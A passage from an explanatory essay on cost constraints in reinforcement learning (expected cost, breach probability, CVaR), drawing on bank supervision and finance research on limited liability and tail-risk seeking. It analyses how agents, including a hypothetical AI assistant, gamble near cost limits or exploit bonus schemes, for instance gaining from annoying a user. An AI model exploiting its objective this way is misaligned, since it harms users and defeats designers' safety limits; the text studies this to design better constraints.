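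Correia and colleagues studied the effects of stricter supervision by comparing American banks that alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who are usually tougher. Chance largely determined which of these banks had a tough examiner when the 2008 crisis began. Supervisors soon had too little time for every bank and concentrated on those they had already identified as troubled, so the early difference persisted. The banks with stricter supervision reported more losses and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, which is a large effect because only 3.4% of the banks in the sample failed.

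Among the banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurer less. The saving was about 9% of their assets, compared with an average cost of about 23%. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 116 failures (Correia and colleagues' 2026 presentation of *Supervising Failing Banks*). One possible reason for the saving is that these banks had less time to gamble. But they had also kept more of their earnings, supervisors may have closed some that were in better condition, and more accurate accounts may have made failed banks easier to sell. Stricter supervision also had a drawback, since banks under it lent less during the crisis, including to businesses whose loans had relatively low default rates.

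## Cost limits in reinforcement learning: expected cost, breach probability and CVaR

The designer of an artificial agent can build a cost limit into the agent's objective, whereas a bank supervisor has to restrain an institution that already has its own aims. But when the cost varies, "keep the cost under 25" can mean several things, and one common meaning gives the agent a reason to gamble as it approaches the limit.

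In *reinforcement learning*, a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and an *episode* is one attempt at the task. The designer may also define a cost, such as one point for each collision. A *constrained Markov decision process* models a task with both rewards and costs. At every step, the agent observes its situation (the *state*), chooses an action, and receives a reward and a cost. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the action. The agent tries to find a policy that maximises its average total reward per episode while keeping its total cost, C, within a limit, d.

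Researchers often compare methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot drives to a goal or a button and incurs a cost for each step it spends in a hazard. In the running tasks, a simulated body moves forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. A common cost limit is 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps.

### What "under 25" can mean

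An *expected-cost constraint* requires

E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many episodes. A *breach-probability constraint* requires

P(C > d) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding the limit. We can also express this with *value-at-risk*, or VaR. The 90% VaR is the smallest amount that covers the cost in at least 90% of episodes, so allowing breaches in at most 10% of episodes is the same as requiring the 90% VaR to be no more than d.

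A CVaR constraint limits the average cost in the worst share of episodes. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use a formula for it that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/(1 − α) } ≤ d.

Here (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't, and α = 0.9 means the worst 10% of episodes.

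To see why the formula works, suppose we raise ν by 1. The first term rises by 1, but the excess falls by 1 in every episode that costs more than ν. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies that decrease by ten, so raising ν lowers the total as long as more than 10% of episodes cost more than ν. The 90% VaR is therefore the ν that minimizes the total. The second term is then the average excess over ν in the worst 10% of episodes, and adding ν gives their average cost.

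We can now compare three policies under a limit of 25. The steady policy always costs 20. The accident-prone policy costs nothing 90% of the time and 200 otherwise. The disaster-prone policy costs nothing 95% of the time and 2,000 otherwise.

| Policy | Mean cost | Chance of exceeding 25 | 90% VaR | CVaR of worst 10% | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 | Expected cost, 10% breach, CVaR |
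| Accident-prone | 20 | 10% | 0 | 200 | Expected cost, 10% breach |
| Disaster-prone | 100 | 5% | 0 | 1,000 | 10% breach |

The disaster-prone policy has a CVaR of 1,000 because half of its worst 10% of episodes cost 2,000 and the other half cost nothing. It still meets the breach limit, and an agent that minimized VaR would choose it over the steady policy.

An expected-cost limit slightly limits how high costs can go in the worst episodes. If costs can't be negative, a mean of 25 allows the worst 10% of episodes to average at most 250, because a higher average would push the overall mean above 25 even if every other episode had zero cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a general version of this bound that allows for errors in the agent's cost estimates.

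A CVaR limit of 25 is stricter than either of the others. The mean cost over all episodes can't exceed the mean over the worst 10%, so it must also be within 25. And if more than 10% of episodes exceeded 25, the worst 10% would average more than 25. But the CVaR limit still allows some breaches. A policy with a cost of 50 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of exactly 25.

Breach limits make sense when every breach is equally bad. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. If the collision destroys the robot, its speed hardly matters. Breach limits become a problem when the cost can keep growing after the breach.

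### An agent that has spent 20 of its 25

Most algorithms enforce a limit by putting a price on cost. For an expected-cost limit, the agent maximises

average reward − λ(E[C] − d),

where the price λ is the amount of reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. For a breach limit, the price applies to the probability of a breach, which amounts to a fixed penalty for any breach, whatever its size. For a CVaR limit, it applies to the excess above ν.

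Suppose an agent has spent 20 of its cost budget of 25 and can finish the episode in two ways that earn the same reward. One always adds 8, and the other adds either 0 or 40 with equal chance. The table shows the average charge for the whole episode under three pricing rules.

| Pricing rule | Sure cost (total 28) | Gamble (total 20 or 60) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for any breach | 100 | 50 | Gamble |
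| 1 per unit of cost | 28 | 40 | Sure cost |
| 1 per unit above 25 | 3 | 17.5 | Sure cost |

The fixed penalty makes the agent gamble even though the gamble costs 12 more on average. The agent would sacrifice up to 50 units of reward to gamble. The cap acts as a requirement to finish at 25 or less, and like the bird that expects too little food, the agent gambles because the sure option is certain to fail. If the sure option added only 4 to the cost, the agent would take it. After a breach, a fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further costs, however large.

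With a constant penalty per unit of cost, the agent compares the sure cost of 8 with the gamble's mean of 20, whether its accumulated cost is 0 or 24. An expected-cost limit applies to the average over many episodes, so reaching 25 in a single episode has no special effect. The agent is also indifferent to variance, so if the gamble added 0 or 16 instead of 0 or 40, its mean would equal the sure cost and the agent would have no preference.

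A CVaR limit is similar to the last row of the table, except that the penalty starts at ν instead of 25. The optimisation sets ν, which determines where the payoff bends. In a policy that meets the limit, ν is at most 25, because the VaR can't exceed the CVaR. If ν is 25, the gamble on 0 or 16 has an average excess of 5.5, compared with 3 for the sure cost, so the agent avoids the gamble. If ν is 20, both have an average excess of 8, so the agent is indifferent. The agent avoids variance only when the possible totals fall on both sides of ν.

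Whatever the value of ν, a gamble with the same or a higher mean cost cannot lower the average CVaR charge. The charge is convex in cost, so by Jensen's inequality, spreading out the cost around the same mean never reduces the average charge. An expected-cost limit makes an agent indifferent to variance in cost, a breach limit can make it gamble near the limit, and a CVaR limit discourages gambles that make the tail worse.

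### The agent has to see its remaining budget

With a fixed penalty for breaches, the agent's best action depends on how much it has already spent. If it had spent only 10, the sure cost would bring it to 18, within the limit, and it would have no reason to gamble. A robot that observes only its location and nearby obstacles can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to act the same way in both. It couldn't follow a CVaR limit properly either, because its observations don't include whether its spending is close to ν.

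*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) explains how to fix this, building on work by Bäuerle and Ott. The best policy for CVaR depends only on the time, the current state and the accumulated cost, so the paper adds one number to the state to track that cost. The number starts at ν and falls by the amount of each cost. If it is below zero at the end of the episode, the agent receives a penalty of λ times the shortfall, divided by 1 − α. For example, if ν is 22 and the costs total 28, the number ends at −6. With α = 0.9, the penalty is 6/0.1, or 60, times λ. Once the state includes this number, fairly ordinary algorithms can handle the problem.

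The method works for other kinds of limits too. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds the remaining goal to the state to solve VaR problems. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists versions for breach limits, CVaR limits and limits that the agent must almost never exceed. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the remaining budget helps determine which states are still safe, since a state may be safe with 20 left to spend but unsafe with 2. For agents that read text instead of sensor values, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) writes the initial and remaining budget into each observation.

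How an agent responds to seeing its remaining budget depends on how the designer penalizes cost. The agent can become more careful as the budget runs low, but if the penalty for a breach is fixed, it can also work out when a gamble is worth taking.

### Early experiments with CVaR limits

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced *worst-case soft actor-critic* (WCSAC), which later studies often use for comparison. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates their consequences. WCSAC adds a safety critic that estimates the distribution of future costs, and it uses the CVaR of that distribution to adjust the penalty on cost. Yang and colleagues reported that it controlled risk better than methods based on average cost.

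Their original safety critic assumed that costs follow a bell curve, in which the average of the worst 10% is the mean plus about 1.755 standard deviations. Our accident-prone policy has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 60, so the method would estimate its CVaR as about 125, but the true value is 200. In a 2023 follow-up, Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the bell curve may underestimate cost. They also tested a critic that learns the *quantiles* of the distribution, the cost levels below which given shares of outcomes fall, and found that it led to more conservative behaviour.

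Too much caution during training can prevent an agent from finding the safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. A short path to the goal cost 2, or 20 if a guard was there. A longer path always cost 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path cost 4.7 on average, which met an expected-cost limit. But it cost 20 in the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long path met the CVaR limit.

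The researchers trained each method ten times with each of two probabilities of meeting the guard.

| Method | Found the long path, 15% chance of a guard | Found the long path, 10% chance of a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic | 60% | 30% |
| Optimistic exploration | 100% | 80% |

The expected-cost agents always took the short path, which was the right choice under their limit. The worst-case agents sometimes got stuck and took neither path, apparently because they overestimated the cost of the long one and rarely tried it. McCarthy and colleagues' method trains several critics and, where they disagree, explores as if the reward were high and the cost low. It uses these optimistic estimates only to gather experience, and still trains the final policy to meet the CVaR limit, but the agent may breach that limit during training.

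### A smaller tail, or just less cost?

McCarthy and colleagues also trained agents on a navigation task with a limit of 10 and episodes of 400 steps. The two tail-based methods in the table aimed to keep the worst quarter of episodes within the limit.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Worst-case soft actor-critic | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
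| Optimistic exploration | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

Training on the tail cut cost in the worst quarter of episodes by about two-thirds while reducing reward by less than a tenth. But the mean cost fell even more. Cost in the worst quarter was twice the mean under the expected-cost limit and about 2.6 times the mean with optimistic exploration. The agents' worst episodes became safer because the agents incurred less cost overall. The expected-cost agents had exceeded their limit of 10, so a stricter penalty on average cost might have achieved some of the same improvement.

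*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, August 2025) applies CVaR to planning. *Monte Carlo tree search* simulates many possible futures from the agent's current position and concentrates on the branches that look best. The paper's version also tracks the remaining budget at each point in the tree and penalises branches whose estimated CVaR exceeds it. A second version adds a safety margin that shrinks as the search visits a point more often.

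They tested both on four simulated driving tasks. The results for motorway driving, on a scale from 0 to 1, were typical.

| Search method | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Existing constrained search | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| CVaR limit | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| CVaR limit with safety margin | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The safest method also earned the most reward, and again the mean cost fell by a larger proportion than the tail cost. The higher reward may be partly because a car that avoids crashes can keep earning reward for speed and for staying in its lane. But a search with no cost limit could also have found any safe driving that earns more, so it is odd that it earned only half as much. The methods probably differed in how well they searched as well as in how they treated risk, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement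 to CVaR.

Keswani and colleagues set the penalty on cost from the CVaR of recent episodes instead of a critic's estimate. For the accident-prone policy, whose mean cost of 20 is below the limit of 25, a rule based on the mean would lower the penalty, but a rule based on CVaR would raise it because the policy's CVaR is 200. Their method had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and in a separate test, training on a smaller and worse share of episodes reduced the average cost further. However, their main results give only mean costs, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

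### The worst episodes in navigation and running

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual episodes. Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms that limit expected cost on three navigation tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten. With a limit of 25, these averages ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

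Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the choice of constraint wasn't their only problem. The exception was one algorithm whose mean cost was 19, well within the limit, but whose mean cost in the worst 10% was 139. It also earned a reward of only 2.9 on a task where the best algorithms earned more than 25.

Tetteh and Fleming then used eight tasks to compare a standard expected-cost method with one adapted from McCarthy and colleagues' optimistic exploration, which penalises the predicted tail of the cost distribution.

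| Task | Expected-cost method: mean | Expected-cost method: worst 10% | Tail-based method: mean | Tail-based method: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 308 | 597 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopper (running) | 70 | 97 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant (running) | 2.9 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d (running) | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 55 | 475 | 58 | 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 45 | 245 | 99 | 397 |
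| CarButton1 (navigation) | 49 | 331 | 88 | 468 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 8 | 76 | 20 | 204 |

The last row is a real example of a policy like our accident-prone one. With a mean of 20, the worst 10% of episodes can't average much more than 200, so nearly all of the tail-based method's cost on this task must have come from those episodes. The method would still have met an expected-cost limit of 25.

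The tail-based method kept the worst 10% of episodes within the limit in every training run on three of the running tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It failed on all four navigation tasks, where it also earned very little reward. The running robots can avoid cost by slowing down a little and still earn plenty of reward. A navigating robot may have to pass close to hazards to reach its goal, and the layout changes between episodes. On PointButton1, only 7% of the tail-based method's episodes combined a cost within the limit with a high reward, which is far too few for even the worst 10% to be safe and successful.

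Stronger limits didn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, with four kinds of constraint: adding the remaining budget to the state, setting the penalty from the CVaR of recent episodes, predicting the tail of the cost distribution separately for each action, and trying to identify states from which the agent could stay safe. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero, but the agents still weren't safe. On the task examined most closely, the worst 10% of episodes still had costs above about 130.

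These failures may not occur in every navigation task. McCarthy and colleagues brought the cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the limit on a version of PointGoal1. But their episodes had 400 steps instead of 1,000, they trained for five times as long, and the worst quarter is a less demanding standard than the worst 10%.

In the running tasks, agents didn't need CVaR to keep tail costs within the limit. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail penalty with a penalty on mean cost, the worst 10% stayed within the limit on both tasks they tried. A standard expected-cost method also succeeded on those tasks when trained with a limit of 5 or 10 and evaluated against a limit of 25, although there was only one training run per setting. If an agent can easily avoid almost all cost, a strict limit on average cost may be enough.

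A small experiment with different numbers of hazards also shows that a policy can meet a limit on breach probability and still have very costly breaches. With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the cost limit of 25, so the policy would have met a 10% limit on breach probability. Yet its ten worst episodes cost 116 on average. Even if the four of those that stayed within the cost limit each cost the full 25, the six breaches must have averaged at least 177. The policy also earned slightly less than zero reward, so the agent was not succeeding by taking these risks.

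### Too few bad episodes to learn from

CVaR depends on rare events, so an agent needs a lot of experience to estimate it. The disaster-prone policy has a true CVaR of 1,000, but there is about a 60% chance that ten episodes in a row will cost nothing. An algorithm that set its penalty on cost from those ten episodes would estimate a CVaR of zero and lower the penalty. Even 100 episodes give only a rough estimate. They contain five disasters on average, but three or seven would not be surprising, and would give estimates of 600 or 1,400 respectively. Tetteh and Fleming's figures rest on ten tail episodes for each trained policy, so small differences between methods mean little.

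CVaR becomes harder to estimate further into the tail. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated CVaR is at most the typical error in the estimated quantiles divided by the square root of the tail share. This bound is about 3 times the quantile error for the worst 10% and 10 times for the worst 1%. In Zhang and colleagues' safety guarantee for tree search, the number of visits required at each point in the tree grows with 1/(1 − α)², where 1 − α is the tail share. To be 95% sure that the CVaR of the worst 10% exceeds the limit by no more than 0.1, when each step costs at most 1, their formula requires about 148,000 visits. It requires 100 times as many for the worst 1%. Practical searches use far fewer visits, so the guarantee does not cover them.

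Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* that the data may not include the worst outcomes, because they may not have occurred yet. They fit a curve to costs that are large but not extreme and use it to estimate the rest of the tail. This uses more of the data, but it works only if the extreme costs follow the same pattern as the large ones. The disaster-prone policy never produces a cost between 0 and 2,000, so there would be no moderately large costs to learn from.

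Rare events also slow learning. In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method, only episodes that cost more than ν contribute to the tail part of each update, so with α = 0.9, about nine in ten episodes give the agent no information about how to reduce its CVaR. The agent also receives the penalty for the excess only at the end of the episode, which makes it hard to learn which earlier actions caused it. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes this sparse signal as a practical difficulty that often leads researchers to cap rewards or introduce risk gradually during training.

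A critic may also measure a different tail from the one the designer cares about. Critics usually discount future costs to stabilize learning. At a typical discount of 1% per step, a collision 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its actual cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore sets its limit on the undiscounted cost of the whole episode and uses discounting only inside the critic.

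This mismatch and the bell-curve assumption could both have contributed to a poor result for worst-case soft actor-critic. When Tetteh and Fleming implemented the bell-curve version with a fixed weight on cost, the worst 10% of its episodes on Hopper had an average cost of 180, seven times the limit. The original method adjusts this weight during training, so it might have done better.

### Caution that costs too much

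An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome may refuse to do anything useful. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed CVaR as a milder alternative, because it averages over the worst share of outcomes. The designer can choose how pessimistic the agent should be by setting the size of that share. As it shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

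Even a milder form of pessimism can reduce reward. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents to manage a building's energy use while keeping the temperature comfortable during random power cuts. The expected-cost agent exceeded the limit of 720, with a mean cost of 773 and an average of 861 in the worst 5% of episodes. The tail-based agent averaged 703 in the worst 5%, but its penalty for electricity use more than doubled. Worst-case soft actor-critic lost even more reward in Tetteh and Fleming's tests on Ant. It kept the tail within the limit but earned −683 in reward, while the optimistic method was also safe and earned 2,656.

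### Plans that change midway

A CVaR limit can also lead an agent to choose a plan that it would later prefer to abandon. Suppose 90% of episodes cost nothing, but in the other 10% the agent must choose between a sure cost of 30 and a gamble with an 80% chance of costing nothing and a 20% chance of costing 100.

At the start, the worst 10% of episodes are the ones that reach the fork. Their average cost is 30 if the agent plans to accept the sure cost and 20 if it plans to gamble, so under a CVaR limit of 25 it has to plan to gamble. But at the fork, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes have a cost of 100 if it gambles, so an agent that recalculated its CVaR there would prefer the sure cost of 30. Economists call such reversals *time inconsistency*.

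An agent that keeps its initial ν doesn't have this problem. Under the original plan, 98% of episodes have zero cost, so ν is zero and the agent is penalized for every unit of cost. At the fork, it compares a certain cost of 30 with the gamble's average cost of 20 and gambles as planned. Someone who saw only its choice at the fork might conclude that its designer had forgotten to limit tail risk.

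Davar and colleagues mention an alternative, *dynamic risk measures*, which produce consistent plans. One version calculates CVaR step by step, working backwards from the end. At the fork, the comparison is between 30 and 100, so the agent chooses the sure cost. The whole task then has a risk of 30 at the start, which is above the limit. The plan stays consistent, but the agent has to reject a task that an ordinary CVaR limit would have allowed.

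## Whether tail limits and penalties restrain an agent drawn to risk

A limit on how often large losses occur can make the largest ones worse, even for an investor who dislikes risk. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor with concave utility whose final wealth must stay above a set level with, say, 95% probability. By trading stocks and bonds, the investor can in effect choose how much money to have in each market outcome. A dollar paid only in a crash is expensive relative to the crash's probability, because most people have less money then.

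Suppose an investor starts with $100 and earns no interest. Her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth, so without a limit she spends on each state in proportion to its probability. A VaR limit requires her to have at least $90 with 95% probability.

| Market | Probability | Price today of $1 in that market | Her wealth, no limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
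| Good | 75% | $0.60 | $125 | $114.06 | $114.06 |
| Poor | 20% | $0.30 | $66.67 | $90 | $84.17 |
| Terrible | 5% | $0.10 | $50 | $45.63 | $63.13 |

Without a limit, she has less than $90 in the poor and terrible markets, which together occur 25% of the time. To comply, she must raise her wealth in the poor market to $90, which costs $7 today. The limit lets her ignore the terrible market, where protection costs the most relative to the chance of needing it. She therefore pays the $7 by accepting less in the good market and in the terrible one, where she now has $45.63 instead of $50. Basak and Shapiro prove the general result that an investor under such a limit insures against moderate losses, leaves the worst cases uninsured up to exactly the permitted probability, and loses more in those cases than she would without a limit.

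They propose instead to limit the average loss below the floor, weighting each loss by the price of a dollar in that state. In the last column this average is at most $4.44, the same as under the VaR limit. The investor has as much in the good market as before, but gives up some protection in the poor market to be much better off in the terrible one. She also falls below $90 five times as often, so a regulator who only counted breaches would think this limit had failed.

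The VaR limit can also make her gamble, because she has to meet it. If the deadline is close and she could still finish on either side of the floor, she puts a larger share of her wealth in stocks than an investor without a limit would, which she never does under the expected-loss limit.

In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, losses in the worst states are only 1–10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit, but often two to ten times as large as under the expected-loss limit. The VaR limit's main fault is therefore that it gives no protection in the worst cases. This problem may be smaller in markets where prices can jump. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that jumps push the investor towards insuring against all losses, though an investor who underestimates the jumps may fail to meet the VaR limit.

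### A trader who barely minds a larger loss

According to *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024), the international banking rules known as Basel III have since replaced VaR with CVaR as the official measure of market risk, because CVaR accounts for the size of losses in the tail.

Armstrong and Brigo argue that CVaR doesn't restrain a trader drawn to tail risk (*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, 2017; published in a journal in 2019 as *Risk managing tail-risk seekers*). The trader has an S-shaped utility function like the one in prospect theory, so each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. This preference may be rational, because a trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, however large the bank's loss is.

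Suppose the trader's pain grows with the square root of the loss, and the bank allows an average loss of up to $1 million in the worst 10% of cases. The trader wants to gain $10 million almost every time. Each row of the table shows one way to do this that exactly meets the limit.

| Chance of disaster | Loss in a disaster | Average loss in worst 10% | Trader's average pain | Average squared loss |
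|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $11 billion | $1 million | 0.01 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1.1 trillion | $1 million | 0.001 | 1.2 million |

As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, the average utility the trader loses to it shrinks towards zero while the CVaR stays the same. Armstrong and Brigo prove that, under certain assumptions, a CVaR limit doesn't lower the best utility the trader can approach. A VaR limit doesn't either, since any payoff that meets the CVaR limit also meets a VaR limit of the same size.

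The proof assumes that the trader can buy or sell any payoff at a fixed price and can promise to pay unlimited amounts. It also assumes that insurance against ever rarer disasters sells for an ever larger multiple of its average payout. The trader needs these high prices because he funds the gain by selling the insurance. In every row of the table, the insurance pays out $1.1 million on average, so a trader who starts with nothing must sell it for about 9.1 times that amount to fund a sure $10 million.

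In the Black-Scholes model, a standard model of stock and option prices, this multiple has no upper limit as long as the expected return on stocks differs from the interest rate, but it grows slowly as the disaster becomes rarer. With the reward for risk that Basak and Shapiro use in their examples and a one-year horizon, it is only 2.7 for a 1-in-100 disaster. It reaches 9.3 for a 1-in-100-million disaster, in which the trader would lose about $110 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. No sensible buyer would pay full price for the trader's promise to pay that much. A smaller gain requires a smaller loss, but the theorem depends on losses having no upper limit.

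It therefore doesn't carry over to agents whose possible losses are bounded. Suppose a robot's cost in an episode is always between 0 and 1,000. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst 10% of episodes then allows the maximum cost in at most one episode in 400, however much the robot's objective favours gambling. The robot can't offset larger disasters by making them rarer, because no episode can cost more than 1,000. But the limit prevents harm only if the bound applies to the harm itself. If the designer counts one point per collision, a collision that injures someone may count no more than one that leaves a scratch.

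The designer also has to apply the limit to the full loss. If an agent with $5 flips the $10 coin, the CVaR is $10 when we count everything lost, but only $5 when we count what the agent pays. A $6 limit would therefore prevent the flip only if it applied to the full loss.

Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting an average in which large losses count more than proportionally, such as the average squared loss in the last column of the table. This average rises as the disaster becomes rarer, so a limit on it rules out the extreme versions. They prove that such limits restrain the trader in the Black-Scholes model.

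Another remedy is to check the risk continuously instead of only at the end. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a risk manager who estimates the possible losses over a short window ahead, assuming that the trader's position stays the same. In one example, the limit applies to the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes over 30 trading days. If that average can't exceed $1 million, the trader can invest at most about $4.7 million in the asset. The trader then can't build the payoffs in the table, because that would sometimes require enormous positions.

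The trader still takes the largest permitted position when the portfolio is in loss, so the limit makes the gambles smaller but doesn't remove the reason for them. The limit also stops working if the trader can buy and sell options directly. Whenever a set of options comes close to the limit, the trader can exchange it for another that meets the limit comfortably but can still lose disastrously in rarer cases.

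### Why larger fines don't help

An agent with limited liability can lose no more than its budget, so any part of a fine above that amount doesn't affect its choices. With one reply left and a budget of 10, for example, the AI assistant values the extremely detailed answer at 9, the moderate answer at 8 and a request for more detail at 1, however large the penalty for a disaster is.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer must instead reward outcomes that the harmful action can't produce. They assume the designer can attach rewards to outcomes but not directly to actions. They show in Proposition 1 that the designer can make the agent avoid a bad outcome if a safe action and the harmful one have no possible outcomes in common. The proof works by adding a bonus to every outcome of the safe action and raising it until the agent prefers that action.

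Asking for more detail always leads to a neutral reaction, and neither answer can produce one, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction is enough to make the assistant ask instead of answering. But asking is worth 1 to the user, while the extremely detailed answer is worth 4.5 on average, even counting its disasters in full. The bonus helps the user only if a disaster does more than 170 points of harm, and in the example it does 100.

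If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, the two remaining answers would have a possible outcome in common, a satisfied user, so the proposition would no longer apply. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the designer then couldn't rule out the disaster at low budgets. That claim is too strong, because their condition is sufficient but not necessary. A bonus of more than 20 points for mild dissatisfaction would make the assistant choose the moderate answer, the only one that can leave the user mildly dissatisfied. But the assistant, which otherwise loses 20 points for mild dissatisfaction, would then gain from annoying the user.

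A fine the agent can afford may even cause it to gamble. With one round left in the coin game, an agent with $10 takes the certain dollar. If it has to pay a $4 fine first, it has $6 and prefers the coin.

### Remedies that act on the cause

The other remedies change how much of a loss the agent bears or how much it has to lose. To compare them, suppose an agent has $5 and one round left in the coin game. It prefers the coin, worth $2.50 to it on average, to the certain dollar. The table shows how large each change must be to reverse this preference.

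| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Larger penalty for losing the flip | No size is enough |
| Bonus for taking the certain dollar | More than $1.50 |
| Liability beyond its own $5 | More than $3 |
| Longer horizon | At least four more rounds |
| Charge for flipping, paid in advance | More than $3 |
| Addition to its budget | More than $3 |

The best evidence that liability matters comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), which studies New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Traditionally, a husband gained control of most of his wife's property, so his creditors could pursue it. New laws in this period protected the wife's property in later marriages, so a banker who married after a law had less to lose than one who had married before it.

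Banks run by men who married after a law reduced their liability had more debt relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. These effects were strongest among bankers whose liability fell most. Age alone wouldn't easily explain that pattern, though men who married later were presumably younger on average, which might have made them bolder. The study compares bankers with more and less liability in general, so it is better evidence about limited liability than about desperation.

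The amount of extra liability needed to deter a gamble depends on the gamble. Suppose shareholders of the bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in deposits must cover some of the losses beyond their $5 million stake. Their average payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Loans | No extra liability | Liable for another 5 | Liable for all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 |
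| Risky, 80 or 120 | 12.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Risky and loss-making, 80 or 110 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |

The middle column resembles *double liability*, a rule at many early American banks under which shareholders of a failed bank could lose roughly their investment again. It removes the advantage of the loss-making loans but leaves a strong reason to make the other risky loans. It can also change who owns banks. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that double liability was associated with more concentrated shareholdings. This could partly defeat the rule's purpose if banks controlled by a few large shareholders take more risk than banks controlled by their managers.

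An artificial agent has no other wealth to seize, but its designer can include the full loss in its objective, even when that loss ends the task. The assistant would then choose the moderate answer. To include the full loss, the designer has to estimate harm that may appear only after the conversation ends.

A longer horizon gives the agent a future to protect, but it can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and a very long conversation ahead. A bad moderate answer would end the conversation unless the budget is above 20, so the assistant may ask for more detail eleven times before it answers anything. Those questions are worth 11 points to the user, while eleven moderate answers would be worth 77 on average if the user stayed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed to deter a risky action is roughly proportional to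 the value of the game divided by the difference in survival chances.

A longer horizon can also lead an agent to gamble more if nobody stops it after a loss. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the trader keeps trading whatever happens. When the asset earns no more than the interest rate on average, the trader gambles if the portfolio is below a certain value and holds only cash above it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this threshold rises with the time remaining, because a gamble then has longer to pay off.

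Charging a constant amount per unit of cost removes the reason to gamble that a fixed penalty creates near a cap. But if the agent has limited liability, and so can't lose more than it has, a charge collected afterwards works like a fine. To deter such an agent, the charge must be collected before the outcome is known, as it would be if a bank's deposit insurance premium depended on the riskiness of its loans. In the coin game, the charge must be more than $3, twice the coin's $1.50 advantage, because half the time it comes out of money the agent would have lost anyway.

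To set a penalty on risk, someone must estimate the risk in advance, which is hardest for rare disasters. A penalty also doesn't limit the total harm, because an agent that earns enough from a dangerous activity will accept the penalty and continue.

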